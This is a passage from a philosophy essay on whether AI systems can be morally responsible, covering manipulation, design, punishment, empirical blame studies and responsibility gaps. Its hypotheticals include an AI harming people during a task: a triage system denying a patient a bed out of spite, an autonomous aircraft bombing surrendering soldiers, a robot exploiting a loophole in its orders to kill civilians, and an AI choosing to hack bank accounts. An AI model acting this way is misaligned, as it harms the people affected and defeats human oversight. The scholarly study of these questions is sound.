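Other accounts emphasised different uses of AI. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) focused on the download in June, when the engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool, which was not the internal tool that the attackers used in October. *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reported that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, spoke about attackers' use of AI. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, disagreed with that emphasis in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He said that the victim's AI was the new element, and that the attackers' other methods, such as the fake recruiter and the stolen credentials, were familiar and did not require an AI model.

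Binance's timeline supports Segal's description of the tool as a means of reaching two more computers. The tool didn't move the money, but it may still have been essential if the attackers had no other way to reach those computers. Segal's remark about the other steps doesn't settle whether they had another way.

Muncaster does not say what the tool did when the attackers used it. If it acted on requests that it treated as the engineer's, it was like the hospital's system with the falsified files in misidentifying who was asking. If the attackers had changed how it worked, the case would be closer to an override. If it only passed commands along, like a remote control, it did not act in any sense that matters for responsibility. The tool would need an excuse only if it were a responsible agent, and neither Segal nor the reporters suggested that it was. After the theft, Binance rebuilt the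 tool and the controls on who could use it.

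## Whether design and training take away control

The developers who first trained the hospital's system also gave it values it had no chance to assess. If their training removed its control in the way the intruder's retraining did, the system is exempt from responsibility, as an infant is, and would be even without the break-in.

### An engineered character

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even a very capable robot may not be responsible for its actions, because of how it came to be the way it is. They suppose that the robot is conscious, has emotions, can foresee the consequences of its actions, and can reflect on its values and keep the ones that reasons best support. Sceptics about machine responsibility usually argue instead that machines lack some capacity, such as consciousness or empathy, and engineers can reply that they will build it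 into the next model.

They rely on a view Mele published in 1995, long before the four-part condition that covers Sally. Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented but has concluded, after years of careful thought, that many things matter more to her than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires brainwashers, who secretly erase Beth's values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. The two women are now "psychological twins", alike in every relevant respect, but Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous. He therefore concludes that autonomy depends partly on how people acquired their values.

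Mele uses the idea of a compelled attitude to explain why some histories are a problem. Such an attitude is "practically unsheddable", meaning that the agent's own psychology prevents her from doing anything that would get rid of it or greatly weaken it. Unless she arranged this herself, the attitude isn't authentically hers. An attitude can also be compelled from birth. Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable values already in place. The devil doesn't bypass any of the agent's capacities, because she had none before, but her values are still compelled.

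Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are like the devil's creature. Their argument has five steps:

1. A responsible agent must be autonomous, at least to some extent.
2. An agent is not autonomous in acting on compelled attitudes.
3. Engineers must give a robot some basic goal, because without one it would do nothing, and wouldn't even learn.
4. The robot can't shed this goal and did not arrange to have it, so the goal is compelled.
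5. The goal guides everything the robot later learns and does, which undermines its responsibility for actions rooted in that goal.

In the third step, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that learning makes no difference. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to get more reward, as measured by a function that its developers wrote. They treat this function as the robot's basic desire. The robot may surprise its developers, but only in how it pursues the goal they chose. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast this robot with a man whose tyrannical father brings him up to be a soldier. He becomes a mercenary, grows uncomfortable with the killing, and eventually gives up nearly all his old values to campaign for peace. They doubt that a robot could do the same. Their *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) repeats the conclusion and adds that if robots can't be moral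 agents, they can't be partially responsible either.

The fourth step is doubtful for a language model. Its reward function is used during training and usually plays no part afterwards. When the hospital's system compares Ruth with Omar, it doesn't calculate a reward. It may care about survival because doing so earned reward in training, much as people like sugar because sugar helped their ancestors survive. For the step to hold, the system would have to be unable to shed its concern for survival itself. Engineers could investigate this by letting the system revise its own standing instructions and seeing whether good arguments ever lead it to change a priority permanently.

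Mele's 1995 book also gives an example that counts against ruling out all designed agents. Athena comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and she can shed any of these values. Mele thought that, other things being equal, she could hold them autonomously. So on the view that Hakli and Mäkelä borrow, starting with ready-made values doesn't prevent an agent from being autonomous, as long as it can shed them.

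People also have some attitudes they can't give up. Few parents could stop caring whether their children live, and they didn't choose to care in the first place. Hakli and Mäkelä say their argument concerns the kind of cause that shaped an agent, so it doesn't threaten the responsibility of everyone whose character has causes. But they also accept Mele's point that compulsion need not come from another agent, which means that evolution could compel an attitude as easily as an engineer could. They could reply that people have many basic concerns and can use one to resist another, whereas a robot with a single goal has nothing to resist it with. That difference would be important, but it would count only against holding single-goal robots responsible.

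### Goals and rules from outside

Courtenage, a computer scientist, argues that designing a machine is like secretly manipulating a person. He distinguishes limiting what someone can do from controlling how they choose. Suppose a manipulator secretly blocks all of a man's options except those that hurt a certain victim. If the man decides to empty the victim's bank account, he may still be responsible, because this may be what he wanted to do. But if the manipulator alters the man's mind so that he can't conceive of sparing the victim, Courtenage thinks the man is not responsible.

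Courtenage says that a machine's design controls how it chooses. People build machines to achieve their own goals, so they fix the machine's goals and how it decides, to get some assurance that it will do what they built it for. A company has a design too, but its members have wills that the design did not create, which is why he thinks companies can be responsible and machines can't. He doesn't think randomness would free a machine, because its designers decided that it should follow the random result. He also doesn't think that letting a machine rewrite its own code would free it, because it would judge every change by standards that came from the original design.

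Courtenage allows one possible exception, which he calls weak design. An example is a robot with the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself. Its makers give it a rough definition of happiness and leave it to learn the rest from the happy people it meets. He concedes that such a robot might be free enough to be responsible, but he doesn't say how weak a design has to be.

This exception could be large. A facial recognition program, one of Courtenage's examples, has a single job, but a general-purpose language model can both assign hospital beds and write poems. A versatile model can still have tightly fixed values, though. Developers could train it to do a thousand jobs and always put the hospital's profits first. On Courtenage's own reasoning, the exception should depend on how tightly the developers fixed the system's priorities.

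Hew's *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* starts with a mousetrap, which follows the rule "if the pressure on the trigger is high enough, close". People supplied that rule, so nobody praises or blames the trap. Hew concludes that a moral agent's rules, and the mechanisms that supply them, must not come entirely from humans outside it. To apply this test, we ask what supplied a system's rules, what supplied the supplier's rules, and so on. If every such chain reaches an outside human after a finite number of steps, the system is not a moral agent.

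Hew thinks that machine learning fails this test because the program that adjusts the system stays as its programmer wrote it. A neural network might pass in principle, but not if humans determine its settings by training it. To pass, a system would probably need to rewrite the part of itself that supplies its rules, so that the source of those rules always traces back to the system and never to a human outside it. Hew says that a sane adult passes because she helps supply her own rules.

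That is a plausible description of adults, but it makes the test easier to pass than Hew suggests. Suppose the hospital's system reviews its past decisions and writes better examples, and its developers use these to train it further. The training changes the process that wrote the examples, so one chain leads back to the system. Hew's test excludes a system only if every chain ends with an outside human, so this system seems to pass. Hew could object that a fixed, human-made program still controls the training, but he would then need to explain why this disqualifies the system and not a woman who revises her principles using a brain whose ways of learning she didn't choose.

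### Professor Plum

Every version of the argument that exempts machines because others shaped them may exempt people too, since nobody chooses their genes, parents or first school. The philosopher Derk Pereboom presses this point with a series of cases, which Moore (2024) sets out in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard‑Line Reply*. Each case features Professor Plum, whose name Liu borrowed for the man in the radio signals. Plum decides to kill White for selfish reasons. He wants to do it, identifies with that desire, and would respond to some reasons against it.

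- **Case 1:** Just before Plum starts to deliberate, a neuroscientist presses a button that makes his reasoning more selfish.
- **Case 2:** Neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life so that, thirty years later, he will reason selfishly enough to kill White.
- **Case 3:** Plum's community trains him rigorously in childhood to reason selfishly.
- **Case 4:** Plum has an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world, and his genes and surroundings lead him to reason in the same way.

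Pereboom thinks that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1 and that nothing relevant changes from one case to the next. He argues that the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond his control determine his decision in every case. If so, Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either, and nobody is responsible in a deterministic world.

The original training of the hospital's system looks most like Case 2, or perhaps Case 3. Anyone who exempts the system from responsibility because of that training, but thinks people could be responsible in a deterministic world, has to find a difference between those cases and Case 4. Someone who agrees with Pereboom can exempt the system, but must also exempt its developers if determinism is true.

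The philosopher Michael McKenna divides the replies to Pereboom into two kinds. Those who give a soft-line reply say that manipulated Plum isn't responsible but differs in some important way from an ordinary person. Those who give a hard-line reply, as McKenna did in *A hard-line reply to Pereboom's four-case manipulation argument* (2008), accept that there is no important difference and conclude that manipulated Plum is responsible.

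### Looking for a difference

A soft-liner may say that Plum's character in Case 1 is too new to be his own, but this doesn't apply to Case 2, where he has had thirty years to develop. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that when someone directly manipulates an agent, the resulting process isn't an exercise of the agent's intentional agency. That would support the hospital system's excuse when an intruder interferes with a decision as it happens. The argument seems less relevant to developers who finished their work months earlier.

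Hakli and Mäkelä answer the comparison with humans by saying that only some kinds of determination undermine autonomy, which is also a soft-line reply. Gudmunsen objected in his thesis that this misses the real challenge. Critics such as Frankfurt and Fischer already agree that a determined agent can be autonomous. They want to know why determination by design is worse than determination by an ordinary human history.

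The thesis proposed that an agent isn't responsible for an action if the action's "causal source" is something another agent did. The causal source is roughly the factor on which the action most reliably depends. This condition generally doesn't exempt humans, because evolution and chance are not agents. Gudmunsen concluded that it does exempt existing machines, including those that developers build with standard machine learning, because their design is usually the causal source of what they do. He thought it might not exempt a machine that evolved in a suitable artificial environment.

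Like other views that focus on the manipulator, this one has trouble excusing Natalie, whose values changed in an electromagnetic storm. Gudmunsen accepted that someone like her could still be responsible, which will not satisfy people who want to excuse her.

Developers may also not be the causal source of particular decisions. Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who knows everything about a deterministic universe. She assembles a zygote so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who performs a certain action thirty years later. If circumstances had been different, she could have assembled it differently to get the same action. The hospital's developers, by contrast, had never heard of Ruth or Omar. With the same training but a different file for Ruth, the system would have given Omar the bed. The developers' work explains why the system cares about survival, but the system's assessment of the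 two patients better explains why Ruth got the bed. On this reading, design threatens responsibility mainly for actions the designers were aiming at.

### Accepting that designed agents can be responsible

Frankfurt takes the hard line about both manipulation and design, because he thinks an agent's history makes no difference. Gudmunsen reports that Fischer takes the soft line about Case 1 and the hard line about Case 2. Fischer treats Case 1 like secret brain stimulation, but thinks Plum's way of making decisions can be his own even though he was programmed from the start. On Fischer's view, the hack could excuse the hospital's system, but its original design would not.

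Hard-liners try to make their view easier to accept by describing decisions from the agent's point of view. Moore discusses the philosopher Sofia Jeppsson's example of the Hologram Doctor, a television character whose actions are ultimately determined by a program that an engineer wrote. Jeppsson says that viewers who watch the Doctor weigh reasons and make difficult decisions don't find it intuitive that he isn't responsible. This may show that a full description corrects a hasty judgment, or only that a good story makes people forget about the engineer.

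Moore rejects the hard line with a sequence of his own. A mad scientist first moves Plum's arm so that it shoots White, although Plum has no desire to kill anyone. Even hard-liners agree that Plum isn't responsible. The scientist then intervenes at earlier and earlier points in the chain of causes, until he is manipulating Plum's brain. Moore thinks that Plum is no more responsible at the end than at the beginning. In the hospital, the sequence would run from forging the system's order, to altering its scores, to choosing its values. A hard-liner can answer that the cases differ in an important way, because Plum's deliberation contributes nothing when the scientist moves his arm, but by the end Plum is acting on reasons that he accepts.

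In *Designing responsible agents* (2025), Gudmunsen is more optimistic than in his thesis. Answering Hakli and Mäkelä, he argues that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility. He considers philosophers' replies to cases like Ernie's and argues that each leaves room for a responsible designed agent, though some limit the design much more tightly than others. A hard-liner would presumably require only that the machine have the right internal structure. Someone who objects to control by another agent would also want the developers to leave much of the machine's character to other influences. If Gudmunsen is right, having designers doesn't by itself exempt the hospital's system from responsibility, though someone could still object to how they made it.

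### Agents without a past

Mele's later condition does not clearly exclude a newly trained system either, because it excuses agents whose long-standing values someone has suddenly reversed, and a new system has no earlier values to erase. In a 2025 paper, Mele discusses "instant agents", who can act in the first moment of their existence. Besides Athena, he considers "minutelings", who live for at most a minute. In his example, scientists grow cloned human bodies, keep them unconscious for years, and then give each one the complete psychology of a real person, including false memories. Mele imagines a minuteling that has to make a morally important decision and makes it just as a normal, responsible adult would. He doesn't take a position on whether it is responsible.

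He can remain neutral because his requirement is negative. A responsible agent must lack a certain kind of history, and an agent with no history lacks it. A positive requirement would be that an agent must have acted before it can be responsible for anything. Fischer and Ravizza's account seems to include one, if agents have to learn from the results of their past actions that their choices affect the world. On that account, the hospital's system would be exempt on its first day, but could become responsible as it learned what happened to its patients.

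Mele points out that if children ever become responsible for anything, then someone can be responsible for an action without being even partly responsible for the character it comes from. He suggests that a weaker principle may be true, that someone with no responsibility at all for their character lacks "full-blown" responsibility for what they do. This might explain why instant agents are so hard to judge. A child's first responsible act is something small, such as helping a playmate find his shoes, whereas the stories about instant agents often involve murder. The hospital's system is just as unusual, because on its first day in use it might decide who lives. If the weaker principle is right, the system could be slightly responsible for that decision, even though the decision is very serious.

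A child's early history can still matter. In one of Mele's cases, manipulators give a nasty child's values to Mickey, a kind little boy who is about to become responsible for his actions, and the next morning he does something unkind. McKenna thinks a child's starting values are just luck, so how they arrived makes no difference. Mele disagrees, partly because Mickey had already changed some of his behaviour after seeing its results, and so had a little control over his old values.

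### Programming and training

A programmer who writes the survival formula writes the rule for choosing between Ruth and Omar, whereas developers who train a language model write a procedure that changes the model. The model begins with random settings and predicts the next token in a huge collection of texts. After each prediction, the procedure adjusts the settings to make the correct token more likely. Later, people or other models rate the model's answers, and the procedure makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Nobody has to write down how much a promise should count against a better chance of survival. The model learns this from examples and ratings, and its developers may not know what it has learned until they test it.

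The table shows whether this difference matters on each view.

| View | Does training differ from programming? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hakli and Mäkelä | No | Learning still needs a goal that engineers chose |
| Hew | Not if people do the training | People still supply the rules |
| Courtenage | Possibly | Training might leave the design weak enough |
| Gudmunsen's thesis | Usually not | The design remains the causal source |
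| Frankfurt and other hard-liners | Not in itself | The agent's present psychology is what matters |
| Mele's later condition | It depends on the timing | Late training can reverse settled values |

For a hard-liner, training may still matter in practice. A trained model might respond to a promise that its programmer never thought of, which a fixed formula can't do. Training would then help make the system responsible, but only by giving it a process that responds to more reasons.

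Training also differs from an upbringing. Parents often explain their rules, and a child can argue with them. The training procedure adjusts a model's settings whether or not the model has seen a good reason to change. Early in training, this doesn't bypass the model's judgment, because the model can't yet assess reasons. By the time people are rating its answers, it may be able to assess them. If training on those ratings then reverses values the model has already settled on, the model is in much the same position as Mickey.

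An official update could therefore excuse the system just as a break-in can. Suppose the developers, with the hospital's permission, retrain it overnight to put former prisoners last. It has had no more opportunity to question this priority than it had after the break-in. The same excuse doesn't cover its original values if it has since had real opportunities to examine and revise them. But developers who want a responsible agent would have to provide those opportunities, and so give up some of the assurance that, according to Courtenage, people want from a design.

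## What blaming or punishing a machine would involve

Suppose the hospital's developers have given their system those opportunities, and it has become a responsible agent. One night it gives the last bed to Omar, although Ruth needs it more, because Ruth once complained about the hospital and the system wants to discourage complaints. Ruth dies. Nobody had tampered with the system, and it knew what it was doing. Her family can fairly blame it, but it isn't obvious what they could do beyond saying so. If the system feels nothing, shouting at it or switching it off won't hurt it. Some philosophers would conclude that it was never responsible.

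### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007) gives the best-known version of this argument in *Killer Robots*. He imagines a military aircraft, controlled by an AI system, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It has reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners or revenge for robots the enemy destroyed, but none of them justifies the attack. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

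Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and the more it learns and decides for itself, the less they can predict or control what it does. The officer who sent it took a risk, as an artillery officer does when shells may land off target. But a shell doesn't choose where to land, and if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame the officer for its choice. That leaves the aircraft, which he argues can't be responsible either:

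1. To hold an agent responsible is to treat it as a fit target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward.
2. So an agent can be responsible only if we can at least conceive of punishing it.
3. Nothing we do to an agent is punishment unless the agent suffers, in a way that we find morally compelling.
4. For the foreseeable future, machines won't be able to suffer in this way.

Sparrow thinks a just war requires that somebody can be responsible for each death, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

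He admits that we could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, send shocks through its damage sensors or destroy it. To decide whether any of this would be punishment, he asks how we would feel if we later learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb. If we had really punished the first one, we would think we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. Few people would feel that way about a machine that had been denied oil for its gears.

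Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever pass this test. If one did, sending it to war would be as serious as sending a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it. This is a good reason not to build such a weapon, but it doesn't show that a machine capable of suffering couldn't be held responsible.

### Whether responsibility requires suffering

Sparrow moves too quickly from blame to punishment in the first step of his argument. A neighbour who doesn't bother to feed the cat deserves blame, but hardly anyone would want to punish him. Sparrow could reply that blame is a mild punishment because it hurts. That may be true of an angry reproach, but a demand for reasons doesn't have to hurt anyone. At most, then, the argument rules out accountability but not answerability.

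Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers also raises doubts about the third step. Child soldiers make decisions that their commanders don't fully control, yet Sparrow thinks the children aren't responsible for them. Although the children can suffer, he says they are unfit for punishment because they don't grasp the full moral significance of what they do, and so can't connect the punishment with the crime. This suggests that understanding might be what matters for machines as well.

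A surgeon who could no longer feel pain, guilt or distress after a brain injury might still seem to understand medicine and morality as well as before. If she took a bribe to move one patient up the waiting list, knowing that another would probably die, her colleagues couldn't make her suffer, but it would be odd to say that she had done nothing blameworthy. They could still demand an explanation, stop trusting her and take away her licence. A defender of Sparrow might answer that someone with no feelings can't really understand why a death matters. That may be right, but then she would be excused because she lacks understanding, whether or not anyone could punish her.

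Perhaps responsibility requires only a general capacity to treat criticism as a reason, which an agent can have even if it ignores criticism on a particular occasion. It is not enough that criticism can change what the agent does, because a dog also changes its behaviour when its owner scolds it. Nor does the agent need a chance to improve after every act, since a murderer who dies minutes after the crime is still responsible for it. A machine might be able to treat criticism as a reason without feeling anything.

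### Building machines to respond to blame

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, uses pluralist theories like Shoemaker's to argue that people can hold machines responsible in some ways but not others. He focuses less on what machines are than on whom or what people hold responsible. He observes that we already fine companies, although a company is unlikely to have the kind of response Sparrow demands. Sanctions might also work on some machines, though Tigard thinks they are less likely to work on a system more intelligent than people. He admits that such responsibility falls short of the robust kind we ascribe to one another.

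In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, the philosopher Zac Cogley argues that engineers should build robots to respond to blame even if the robots feel nothing. Any robot that works among people will sometimes make moral mistakes. People learn from theirs partly because others criticise them and they feel guilty, so Cogley argues that a robot needs something that serves the same purpose. He calls this "machine guilt", and it doesn't require pain. The robot must represent that it acted wrongly and how serious the wrong was, and these representations must cause it to revise its view of what it may do.

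Cogley thinks such a robot would deserve blame because blame could serve its usual functions. These include judging an act wrong and getting the wrongdoer to acknowledge the fault, and the robot can act wrongly, acknowledge the fault, and report what it is changing. He limits the robot's responsibility to the kind of work its training covers. He accepts that punishment may by definition involve harm, so he uses "punishment*" to mean disabling or destroying a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. Punishment* could still teach the robot and show the enemy that their deaths matter. If people would miss only the pleasure of hurting the wrongdoer, Cogley thinks they should question their desire for it.

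Zając makes a related reply to Sparrow in *Punishing Robots*, which distinguishes four purposes of punishment: incapacitation, rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. Engineers can incapacitate a robot by switching it off, rehabilitate it by retraining it, and deter it by threatening its goals. Suppose a robot has orders to clear a house of armed enemies, and its goal is for a human reviewer to declare the mission a success. If it kills an unarmed person, the reviewer will declare the mission a failure with probability 0.9. Even if killing would otherwise guarantee success, the robot would have only a 0.1 chance of a good verdict, so it will kill an unarmed person only if it estimates its chance of success without killing to be below 0.1.

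Zając mentions a flaw in a simpler version of the orders, which allows up to three civilian deaths. If a robot clears three of four rooms without killing any civilians, and the last room has three civilians in it, the robot can throw in a grenade without failing its mission. Zając proposes letting humans change the orders as the mission proceeds. The example also shows that the robot avoids killing civilians only because their deaths might make it fail the mission. People can deter such a robot, but this doesn't show that it is to blame for anything.

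Zając argues that retribution is the only aim of punishment that requires suffering, and that it has too little value to outweigh the lives that autonomous weapons might save. States often give up retribution for peace, as the Allies did when they granted immunity to the Japanese emperor Hirohito. This is a strong reply to Sparrow's case against the weapons, but it doesn't address his claim that the machine isn't responsible. An army could have good reasons to use a weapon that can't be blamed.

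### Correction or blame

Sceptics will say that switching off a robot, retraining it and adjusting its incentives are forms of maintenance. Strawson thought we manage people in a similar way when we stop treating them as people we can reason with. Tigard notes Wallace's related objection that theories which justify punishment by its results don't fully explain the attitudes involved in blame, and may fail to separate wrongdoers from everyone else. For example, if shouting at an innocent robot made it more careful, such a theory could recommend shouting at it.

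Cogley makes the objection harder to avoid by asking why engineers shouldn't skip the punishment and build a robot that revises its views as soon as someone tells it that it did wrong. He accepts this as an option but says the robot would still deserve punishment. The sceptic can reply that telling the robot about its mistake is then no different from filing an error report.

Whether correcting a machine counts as blaming it arguably depends on how the correction works. Suppose a hospital's system gave Ruth a bed that a doctor had promised to Omar. An engineer could edit the system's settings so that promises count for more, which would bypass its judgment. Or Omar's family could complain to the system, which might find the doctor's note, agree that the promise gave Omar the stronger claim, admit its mistake and give promises more weight from then on. The result might be the same, but in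 the second case the system would have changed because it assessed the complaint and found it justified.

Researchers could test for this by sending the system 50 sound complaints and 50 unsound ones, such as complaints about promises that nobody made. If it changes its view after 48 of the sound complaints and 3 of the unsound ones, it is probably assessing them. If it changes its view after 48 of the sound complaints and 46 of the unsound ones, it gives in to nearly every complaint, and the sceptic is right to call this correction. Cogley's description of machine guilt doesn't clearly rule out the second kind of system, because a robot might represent itself as guilty whenever someone accuses it.

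A system that passed this test could reasonably be called answerable. Whether it would also be accountable depends on the purpose of sanctions. If they are meant to change the wrongdoer's mind or reassure the victims, the system may not need feelings. But if a wrongdoer deserves to suffer, as retributivists think, Sparrow is right that nobody can give an unfeeling machine what it deserves.

### How people judge machines

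Experiments suggest that many people don't baulk at the idea that a machine could be morally responsible, although Sparrow writes that they typically do. In one experiment that Cogley describes, a robot called Robovie wrongly told players that they had lost a game, and 65% of them thought it was at least somewhat accountable, while nobody thought this of a vending machine.

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) compared how responsible people hold machines and humans for bail decisions. The study used the cases of 100 real defendants from Florida whom a program had scored for their risk of reoffending. In the first experiment, 200 people in the US read about judges who followed bail advice from either an AI program or another judge. In the second, 194 people read about a court where the program and human judges took turns making the decisions.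 Each participant saw four cases involving the program and four involving only human judges, and rated statements about eight forms of responsibility on a scale from −3 to 3.

Participants gave the humans more responsibility for the task itself, including the duty and authority to carry it out. They rated humans and the program similarly for causing the result, deserving blame and owing compensation. But blame and compensation received the lowest ratings, so participants didn't blame either much. The highest ratings were for having to justify the decision, and participants expected a program that decided for itself to do this as much as they expected it of a judge. This fits the idea that machines could be answerable without being fully accountable.

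People may want a machine to explain its decision, yet blame it no less once it does. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) tested this in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, partly with a case much like the hospital's. They had 406 people read about Taylor, who came to an emergency room with symptoms of a heart attack. An AI system classed her as non-critical. Depending on the version, the system gave no explanation, or its explanation was that she had no pre-existing conditions or that she was a woman. The ending also varied, and after eight hours she either saw a doctor or died.

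The innocent explanation made little or no difference to how much people blamed anyone. The sexist explanation clearly increased blame for the developer but barely affected blame for the system. Participants' general views about machines mattered more. The 37% who mentioned the developer or the hospital when explaining their rating of the system blamed it considerably less than the others did. But the explanations were only a sentence long, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to a detailed account of the system's reasons.

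*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports the experiments that bear most directly on control. The experiments varied who decided to make money by hacking bank accounts. About 160 people judged the first three situations in the table, and another 160 judged the last two. The figures are average ratings of blame from 0 to 100.

| Situation | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
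|---|---|---|
| Human tells the AI to hack accounts | 47 | 87 |
| Human asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |
| AI tells the human to hack accounts | 57 | 87 |
| AI asks for money and the human chooses to hack | 25 | 94 |

People blamed the AI more when it chose the harmful means, but choosing the goal as well made no further difference. Following an order seems to have excused the AI much more than it excused a person, who received 87 points for carrying out the same instruction. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human is freer to refuse. The first two rows are an imperfect test of control because the human in the first row is also a criminal, and participants may have judged the AI more kindly by comparison.

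None of these experiments varied whether an intruder had tampered with the machine, and an AI that receives a criminal order may still be able to refuse it. The evidence about manipulated people is better. Murray and Lombrozo, in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, confirmed earlier findings that people hold someone less responsible if another agent manipulated that person. It is reasonable to expect a similar effect for a hacked machine, but people judged humans and AI systems under orders differently, which suggests that the effect might not be the same size.

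People's willingness to blame a machine doesn't seem to depend much on whether they think it can suffer. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for harms involving AI, such as the deletion of a business's data. Of the 190 whose answers passed a check in both of their cases, 36% gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one. The jurors also rated how far the AI systems they use can feel pain and pleasure, and two thirds rated both at zero. These ratings were at most weakly related to how much fault they gave the AI. A meta-analysis, *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), likewise found that people treat some AI systems as moral agents without thinking they are conscious or have free will.

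### Why the practice needs a justification

These results count against Sparrow's claim about what people find hard to imagine, but people could be wrong to blame machines. They may also mean something different by "blame" than philosophers do. Lima and colleagues deliberately left the word undefined in their 2023 experiments, so some participants may have blamed the AI only in the way one might blame a faulty brake for a crash.

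The judgments also respond to things that can't affect whether a machine is responsible. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) gave people a story about dangerous health advice from "Dr. AI" and varied whether the wording presented it as an agent or an instrument. The wording changed how people assigned responsibility. A newspaper could likewise change its readers' minds about the hospital's system by calling it a decision-maker instead of a tool, but this wouldn't make the system any more responsible.

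Another reason for caution is that jurors' fault percentages are hard to treat as measurements of what each party deserves. Nguyen and colleagues told their jurors that the law can't assign fault to an AI system and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had each originally given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to its user and 15% to the AI itself. One moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another increased the other three shares roughly in proportion. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, more than doubling the victim's share although the victim had done nothing new. In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, the victim, the user or both received more fault than before.

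Even a consistent practice of blaming machines could have bad effects. *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that people may excuse a harmful outcome by saying that "the system decided", or follow a system's advice without checking it. If the hospital's doctors stop questioning the system's decisions because everyone is content to blame it, more patients may die.

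## Who is responsible when the machine is not

If the hospital's system is exempt from responsibility or has an excuse, the dead patient's family will look for a person or a company to hold responsible. With older machines, this was usually straightforward. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes the traditional rule that the operator is responsible for what happens if the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Responsibility depends on control, and the operator has control because the manual tells her what the machine will do.

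### Machines that learn

Matthias argues that this rule fails for machines that change their own behaviour. In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower learn from traffic patterns. One day they leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody gave the lifts a bad command, and the manufacturer wrote a sound program. But the lifts have since adjusted the program's settings, and the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Better engineering wouldn't remove all such errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

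Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over some of these machines to be responsible for what they do. He calls this the responsibility gap. Society must either stop using the machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face the gap.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich later proposed a more exact definition, which List adopts. There is a responsibility gap when three things are true:

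1. A "merely minimal agent", which can act but can't be responsible, does something.
2. Nobody else is fully responsible for it.
3. If a normal human had done it, that person would have been responsible.

The version of the system that can't treat a promise as a reason is a clearer example of a responsibility gap than the original bed case. If it gives Ruth a bed that a doctor had promised to Omar, when the promise should have decided the matter, it does something a human would be to blame for. There is a gap if neither the developer nor the hospital is to blame. In the original case, a doctor who gave Ruth the bed because she was more likely to survive would be answerable for the choice but would have a good justification, so no blame would be missing.

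Matthias's argument is weakest where it moves from unpredictability to a lack of responsibility. Matthias admits in a note that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without proper warnings, and List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses anyone. In another of Matthias's examples, a program looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its programmers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely, and Matthias thinks they can't justly be held responsible for the false alarms. But they chose that trade-off, so a healthy patient who was told she had cancer could fairly ask them to defend it, even though they couldn't have predicted her result.

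### Many hands and many things

Even when somebody is responsible, it can be hard to find out who. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener imagines a fatal accident involving a self-driving vehicle. Engineers wrote the control software, testers simulated unusual conditions, compliance officers checked the software against the rules, designers decided how to alert the user, and the user was more or less attentive. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Mark Coeckelbergh adds a problem of "many things", since several pieces of technology may also have contributed. The hospital's decision might depend on a language model, a records database, bedside monitors and the software that carries out the order, each from a different company.

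Responsibility also depends on the order of events, even when the same people and machines are involved, so an investigator needs to know when each of them did what. Suppose the hospital installs the system in April and Omar dies in May. If the developer discovered in March that the system ignores promises and warned the hospital, the hospital is to blame for using it without a safeguard. If the developer knew in March but kept quiet, the developer is to blame. If the developer discovered the flaw only in June, neither of them knew in time, and the family would have to ask whether reasonable tests would have revealed it earlier.

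These are mostly problems of evidence. A murder without witnesses still has a murderer, and several people may be to blame for a death that twenty contributed to. A responsibility gap would be worse, because even with a complete record of events, we would find no one who was fully responsible.

### The person who pressed start

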